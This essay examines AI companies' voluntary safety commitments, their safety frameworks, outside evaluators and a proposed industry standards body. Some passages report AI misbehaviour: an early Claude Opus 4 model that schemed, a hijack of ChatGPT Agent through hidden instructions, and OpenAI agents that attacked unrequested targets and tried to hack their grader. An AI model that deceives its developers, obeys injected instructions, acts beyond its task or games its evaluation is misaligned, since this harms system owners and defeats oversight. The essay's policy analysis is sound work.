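In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies to make eight commitments on safety testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses or runs a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled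 the rest with their co-authors.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average, from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They scored well where they had their own reasons to publish. For example, all 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Watermarking had the highest average of any commitment, at 92%, but that figure is misleading because companies that make no images or audio received full marks.

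In effect, Wang and colleagues measured disclosure. A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company might guard its weights well without telling anyone how. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Meta earned one for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The scores are still useful, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments and the public had no other record.

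Forum members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because companies got credit for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and most of those that earned it did so through the Forum. That credit explains at most about three percentage points of the gap. The type of company probably explains more. The non-members included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, and some commitments made little sense for companies that mostly use other people's models. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that followed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study can't show how much any of them changed.

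### A pledge with a deadline

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025, stating which risks it considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below their thresholds. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later.

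The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish safety frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. That timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The deadline had less effect on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had published frameworks before the Seoul summit opened. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 signatories had a published framework by the end of 2025. This is the clearest case of a joint pledge changing what companies did, though the change was only in what they published.

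These documents also have a common format. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards. All five name critical risks, set thresholds, describe how the company will test for them, and specify what it will do when a model crosses one. They differ in who has authority. Anthropic, for example, gives the decision to a responsible scaling officer together with the chief executive, while OpenAI has a safety advisory group. Most of the frameworks do not specify whether the people in charge will have enough staff and money. They also tend not to explain how a threshold relates to the likelihood and severity of harm, so it is hard to tell whether two companies' thresholds are equally strict.

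Companies that missed the deadline faced few consequences. xAI said it would finish its framework within three months and then took about six. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed in Seoul and still had no framework in June 2026. Google had a framework but released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the dispute went no further because the pledge had no procedure for deciding who was right.

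### Commitments by Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments coordinated by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with a government research institute. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support safety research. These commitments cover much of the same ground as the Seoul text, but the companies did not promise to name a level of risk at which they would stop.

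None of these three companies had published a safety framework by June 2026. This is weaker evidence about their behaviour than it would be for an American company, because Chinese law already requires developers to have public chatbots assessed and registered, and companies may see no need for a voluntary document as well. The legal requirements also make it difficult to credit the alliance with any precautions the companies do take. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, calls for joint verification so that outsiders can check and compare how companies carry out their safety commitments, which suggests that no such system exists yet.

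### Grades that rarely rise

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades the largest developers about twice a year. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

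| Company | Forum member | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | No | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D | F |
| Mistral | No | F | Not graded | F |

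Forum members again got better grades than the other companies, but they are also the companies with the most money and public attention. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one got a higher grade and four got lower ones. These changes partly reflect the Institute's new indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a change in reviewers.

The index also gives credit for the pledges themselves, so the four companies with no safety framework still gained some credit in that area for signing commitments that one reviewer called generic. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also gained a little for having dedicated safety teams. Two other indicators measure whether a company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably disagree with that statement and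 still test its models carefully. These indicators probably had little effect on the ranking, since the reviewers could give them as little weight as they liked.

A more serious limitation is that the Institute cannot verify what companies write and has to assume it is true. It says it often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and cannot judge how much companies invest in protecting their model weights. It can draw more reliable conclusions from safeguards missing from a document, because a company may ignore good rules but is unlikely to stay stricter than its own rules for long if competitors are gaining on it. Reviewers could see, for example, that OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders override its safety advisers, and that xAI's has no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

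The index puts some pressure on companies to disclose more. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported in December that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. By the following summer, xAI had stopped answering it. xAI received a D for sharing information but apparently faced no other penalty.

### Promises that depend on competitors

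The 2026 index also found that four Forum members had weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic had committed to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models, but the third version of its framework says it will consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

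Conditional pledges often worked in the simulations by Han and colleagues, but there every violation was visible and punished. Under the companies' frameworks, each company decides for itself whether its competitors are being careless, based on whatever it knows about them. If OpenAI relaxes a requirement because it believes Google has, and Google does the same because of OpenAI, both can say they kept to their frameworks.

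The Forum would be an obvious place to settle such questions, because four of the companies concerned already meet there, but nothing suggests that it tried. All four were still members on 4 June 2026, when Meserole testified. They may not have broken the Forum's rules, since it asks only for a review process that "may" delay a release, and a company with a conditional promise still has such a process.

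Other consequences were mild. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the company still received the highest grade for its framework. The grade was reasonable, because the new framework remained the most detailed and provided for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, which none of the weaker frameworks did. But the index therefore gives a company little reason to keep a burdensome promise as long as its competitors promise even less.

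By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed keeping the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each proposal would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of the companies said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge whether the conditions had been met. Settling these questions is a job for a coordinating body, but the existing ones have neither the authority nor the staff to do it.

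### What lawmakers took over

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to the state laws that followed. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws, and the European Union's code of practice asks developers for a framework too. A dozen companies had already written such frameworks, so legislators did not have to invent the idea or persuade companies that it was workable. The Forum's definitions and reports probably made the drafting easier as well. If the Seoul pledge brought such laws forward by even a year, this may turn out to be its most valuable effect, although no one can know what legislators would have written without it.

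Upcoming legal duties also affected the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observes that five companies published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. This is what the shadow of hierarchy would predict, and it suggests that some of the recent improvement in disclosure came from the law rather than the pledges. The same deadlines may also have encouraged companies to weaken their promises. A company can safely publish a pledge to pause while nobody can enforce it, but once a state can fine the company for ignoring its own framework, its lawyers have good reason to remove any promise it might not want to keep.

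## What outside examiners with access to several developers have changed

Several outside organisations see more of the developers' work than graders, who rely on public documents. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office are government bodies. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are private. Only the AI Office can penalise a developer, so the work of the others is a fair test of what checking can achieve without sanctions.

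### Two institutes that have to ask

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK institute is part of the British government's technology department. Neither has a general legal right to see an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and both let the UK institute test their models. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received its o3 model before release, including early checkpoints (versions saved during training). It named both institutes and three private testers. OpenAI reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decides much of what the public learns.

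The clearest successes concern security flaws. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI found two flaws that OpenAI's engineers first thought harmless because of other protections. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with hidden instructions to the agent and took control of its session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards because of one kind of jailbreak the institutes found.

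The products did change, though the evidence comes from the companies. Any developer would want these fixes, since a hijacked agent harms paying customers and a day's repair costs almost nothing. Neither company described a finding that delayed a release.

CAISI doesn't need permission to evaluate a model whose developer has published its weights. In September 2025 it released a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on one of them were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. CAISI could publish its findings freely, but it could not see how DeepSeek trained the models or ask the company to fix them.

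The institute has also had trouble keeping a leader. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall would become its director, but by the end of July the director had resigned. It is hard for developers to build a working relationship with an examiner whose leadership changes between model releases.

### Voluntary access and export controls

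A US executive order of June 2026 kept it voluntary for developers to give the government access to new models before release. But the Commerce Department has a stronger tool in export controls, which restrict which foreigners may receive sensitive technology, and it used them against Anthropic's Fable 5.

The episode is the strongest example of outside authority over a US developer's model, and that authority came from law. No examiner working by consent has had comparable power. But export controls are a poor way to regulate safety because they determine who may receive a technology, not which safeguard would make it acceptable. The statute behind them also exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a developer that disagreed with the government's assessment would have few ways to contest it. This is much of LawAI's objection. ARI complained that the administration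 had not specified its criteria. Without them, rival developers could not learn from the case what they needed to fix.

CAISI is in the Commerce Department, as is the office that administers export controls. A developer might volunteer a model to avoid a surprise later, or hold it back for fear that the results would justify a restriction. Developers are therefore under some pressure even though testing is formally voluntary. If a developer adds a safeguard after CAISI tests its model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because of the finding or because of the department's other powers.

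### The European code and the office behind it

European law gives an examiner the access that CAISI has to request. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this group. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signatories promise to follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and give the AI Office a largely unredacted report on each model by the time they release it. With some exceptions, they must also have independent evaluators test the model.

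OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the early signatories. A company that refuses the code must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. This is a sensible answer to the free-rider problem, because a developer gains little by staying out.

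Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. The developers that the code would cover also had separate workshops with the drafters. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that industry's role in writing standards, and the discretion developers keep, could weaken the constraints. The discretion is probably the bigger concern, because each developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore both follow the code while taking very different risks.

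The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, several times FINRA's largest penalty. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

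Four months is too short to show whether the office will use these powers against a large developer. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the expertise and money the job requires. They also expect trouble over who is responsible for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, which could slow the response when an agent causes harm. The Act's clearest effect so far is the fuller safety frameworks it probably prompted.

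### Examiners inside the companies

Private examiners used to work mostly on nearly finished models, shortly before release. One unusually clear result came in 2025, when Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, found frequent scheming in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it. Anthropic released a corrected version. It said it had found the underlying fault in parallel, and it did not ask Apollo to formally assess the final model. Anthropic might well have fixed the fault without Apollo, and Apollo could not confirm that the correction worked.

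Tests before release come too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company before then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the model alone also can't show how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which much of the risk depends on. Apollo cites a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The cause of the incident arose at a much earlier stage of development than a final test would have examined.

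In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. No outsider could enforce either company's promise, but both companies had announced arrangements within about two months. Companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

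Anthropic went further by giving a METR team employee-like access, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits these criteria awkwardly because it also sells services built on Claude.

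A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organisations. All four have a narrower scope than METR has at Anthropic.

| Examiner | Access | What it may publish | What the developer can hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI and the UK institute | Models before release, by agreement | Some reports of their own; much appears in system cards | Depends on agreements that are mostly private |
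| EU AI Office | Documents and models, by law | Findings, subject to rules protecting trade secrets | Little from the office itself |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Its own conclusions | Sensitive details |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and monitoring records from one large training run | Its assessment | Confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, for four months | Two reports | Confidential information and unconfirmed staff statements |
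| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | A report on released models | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work proceeds | Confidential information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI does not pay Transluce but covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests were refused. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish what it finds there, even if it finds a dangerous fault. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee would receive that finding in the unredacted report, but this would help only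 if the committee acted on it.

Apollo's team of six cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that the company switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no log is available, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused and that the refusal limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. That right lets readers discount a weak assurance, but they would still not learn what the engineer said about the monitor.

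Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of examiners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce also says its access is not like an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may well make models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason for confidence than an examination designed for them by Goodfire would.

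### METR's reports on Anthropic

METR has worked with more developers than most examiners. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot it ran in those two months at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. This is close to what a coordinating body's inspectors would do, except that each company could have refused.

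METR's dealings with Anthropic show most clearly what an outside examiner can change. In February, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests. It published a second review anticipating changes to the report, and expected the revised public version to follow. The criticism therefore seems to have improved the report, and METR had no reason to ask for more because it thought the model safe.

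The next examination went much deeper, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studying from 12 August to 29 October whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

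METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation.

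Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rivals speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered. Readers can check the calculation from benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR on why it thinks AI is responsible. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than it would like.

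### A dispute over a factor of two

The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold: the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

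Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two and that it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

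This criticism was fair because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial beside the uncertainty in any of these estimates, yet the public wording put the company on the safe side of its own threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Without access to the private version, nobody outside the company would have known how close the decision was.

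Anthropic mostly accepted METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of them matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in early November it told the SEC in a filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

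The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but the company had signalled the change before the report appeared. Securities law may also have contributed, since a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors about a risk it knows of. METR's reports gave the public new information and may have affected when Anthropic declared the threshold met. METR could not force the company to train more slowly or hold back a model.

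### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) offer a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for judging how much confidence such examinations deserve. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

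In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the highest level in existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They wanted the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, which would require more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

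METR's autumn work at Anthropic was probably between levels 1 and 2. METR had the internal information that level 2 requires, and it found a misleading public statement by comparing it with private records. But it examined only one question and had to accept most of the company's data without verifying it. OpenAI's pilots also go beyond an ordinary pre-release test, because Apollo will study training and internal use. They are still closer to level 1 because their scope is limited, at least until OpenAI grants the broader access that it and Transluce intend for 2027. A CAISI test of a nearly finished model is at level 1 at best.

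The scale is useful mainly because it discourages companies from describing every outside test as an audit. The people who proposed it might be expected to favour more work for auditors, since Brundage leads an organisation that promotes auditing, and employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the many co-authors. But they also propose rules that would constrain auditors, such as disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

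### What the developers' consent costs

Examiners' expertise was enough to change a product when the fix was easy and the developer wanted it, as with ChatGPT Agent. Access let METR discover that Anthropic's public and private estimates differed, and publication gave the company a reason to respond. The restriction on Fable 5 had the backing of law, the only one of these sources of influence that works on a developer that does not want to cooperate.

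A developer that controls access can limit an examination without interfering with its conclusions, because it chooses the examiner, the period and often the question. OpenAI asked METR to study its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, so the study might miss a problem elsewhere. A company can also stop inviting an examiner after a harsh report. Anthropic did not stop inviting METR after METR criticized it in May, which is encouraging, but that report concluded that the risk was very low. A finding that threatened an expensive release would be a harder test of the relationship.

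Consent also makes companies hard to compare. METR's pilot covered four developers but not xAI or the Chinese laboratories, and some of the developers it left out had the weakest published safety practices. The autumn study covered only Anthropic, the developer that offered the most access. Outsiders therefore know more about accelerating research there than at its rivals, and a careless reader might conclude that Anthropic is the most dangerous. A developer that expects this reaction has a reason to keep examiners out.

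Anthropic has also withheld the unredacted METR report from elected representatives. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked for it, but the company declined on 4 December, again citing the risk of accelerating other developers. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent the company from sharing it with the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

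Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a leak could speed up the race it says it wants to slow. But its answer lets the company decide which public bodies may see evidence about a risk to the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and a redacted version to the public. A law could require this while leaving decisions about training and release to the developer, and a regulator could then check whether the redactions hid anything important.

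## The attempt in 2026 to found a standards authority

In July 2026 the US government was considering a regulator that might have had such access. Claims Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, much as FINRA does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it.

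Officials hoped the plan would satisfy both AI developers and Wall Street. Developers wanted to know what the government expected of them. Anthropic and OpenAI had both objected to the recent restrictions on their models as excessive, although OpenAI had made significant changes to its model at the government's request. Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and under the plan they would have helped set the safety standards. This is a sensible role for customers, since a bank has more reason than a developer to want strict tests of whether a model can hack banks.

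Officials worked faster after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American systems and contributed to a fall in AI shares. They wanted to give American companies clearer rules. But David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, responded to Kimi K3 by saying that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models.

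The plan left open which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The SEC's role was especially unclear because OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held. Even a signed executive order would have created a much weaker body than FINRA, because a president can tell federal agencies what to do, including which developers to buy from, but only Congress could have made membership compulsory or given the body FINRA's power to fine.

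Trump did not sign one. Accounts of why differ slightly, and all rest on unnamed sources. Stan attributes this to a lack of support for the draft inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, 李 attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts could be true, since their objections may have persuaded officials. Nvidia sells chips to most of the large developers, so a regulator that slowed training could have reduced its sales.

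Hassabis's similar proposal had meanwhile won praise from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The Information commented in July that such accolades "won't get us far", which proved correct, because the praise did not commit anyone to act and opponents only had to prevent one order from being signed.

### Three companies go ahead alone

According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. This weakened the threat of regulation, because a company that dislikes regulation could delay it by prolonging the talks.

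The three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September and credited Hassabis with the idea. Unnamed people who spoke to The Information for its 24 September report are the source for almost everything else about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, including its name, functions, timetable and the decision to go ahead without government oversight.

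The same sources named possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI until June; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. But 李 adds that the working group had not formally contacted some of the candidates, so the list may reflect the founders' hopes more than who will run the body.

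Two candidates for scientific adviser would bring expertise but also conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, and the authority would set the qualifications for examiners like METR. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The authority would need rules about when an adviser must stay out of a decision.

### Four functions and no penalties

The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, turn developers' earlier pledges into specific practices, and decide who is qualified to audit them.

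More specific pledges would make developers' thresholds easier to compare. A common standard could specify which biology test to use, how many attempts the model gets, and whether testers must switch off its safeguards.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. To cover an incident like this, a reporting rule would have to apply to tests and internal use, set a deadline for telling other developers about it, and require the company to warn the owner of any system its agents had entered.

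The authority could gain some influence by certifying auditors. If customers and insurers accepted only certified audits, an auditor that approved careless work could lose its certificate and its business. However, the developers who fund the authority might prefer lenient auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI already runs some, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add further tests. Duplicate testing would waste the time of scarce experts, but a second tester might catch something the first had missed. CAISI also could not easily share tests containing classified information with a private body.

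Membership was also unsettled. The authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, although Thomas and Hoefer had both wanted someone other than the members to set that threshold. The first round was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, though their later models might cross the threshold. No report explained how the authority would make non-members comply, or what would happen to a member that released a model that had failed a test.

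### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Trump hosted the heads of the major AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments are voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and strong internal controls. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies also agreed to oversight by their boards and that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

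Zuckerberg spoke in favour of the audits and controls at the White House, and Nvidia signed too. The two companies whose chiefs had reportedly helped to stop a regulator accepted outside audits within weeks. Perhaps they had objected to the regulator's power rather than to the audits. Making a voluntary promise is also much easier than accepting a regulator.

The accord covered six companies, twice as many as had founded the authority. They promised independent audits, so someone had to decide what an audit should cover and who counts as independent, which was an obvious job for the authority. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

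By 5 December, however, the three companies had not announced a launch, a chief executive or any additional members. Their reported target was the end of 2026 or early 2027, so they weren't yet late.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

Some of what the founders might want to do could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the motive.

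An agreement to delay new models could look like a limit on output. Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer pays $10 million a month for AI services and that a new model would do the same work for $6 million. If the leading developers agree to hold back their new models for three months, the customer loses $12 million. A successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its loss, so this one customer could recover $36 million.

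Concern for safety is not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court refused to let them argue that competition itself was bad for the public. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. Joint safety work can also lead to antitrust accusations. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using their cooperation on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the carmakers settled without admitting it.

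The risk depends on what the companies agree to do, roughly as follows.

| Agreement | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share jailbreaks and incident reports | Low | Nobody has to sell less, provided the companies leave out prices and release plans |
| Write a common safety test | Low to moderate | Buyers can compare models, but the founders could design the test to suit their own |
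| Refuse to deal with a developer that fails | Moderate to high | Members could use the rule to exclude a rival |
| Delay all new models or limit the pace of progress | High | Customers would have to wait for better or cheaper products |

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination that would help slow progress are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The lightest form of support is a letter in which the Justice Department says it does not intend to challenge a planned arrangement. This would reassure the companies a little, but a state or a customer could still sue.

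Congress could instead pass an exemption. The safest version would cover only named activities, require government observers at meetings, ban discussion of prices, and expire on a set date. A broad exemption for "AI safety" would let companies call almost any delay a precaution.

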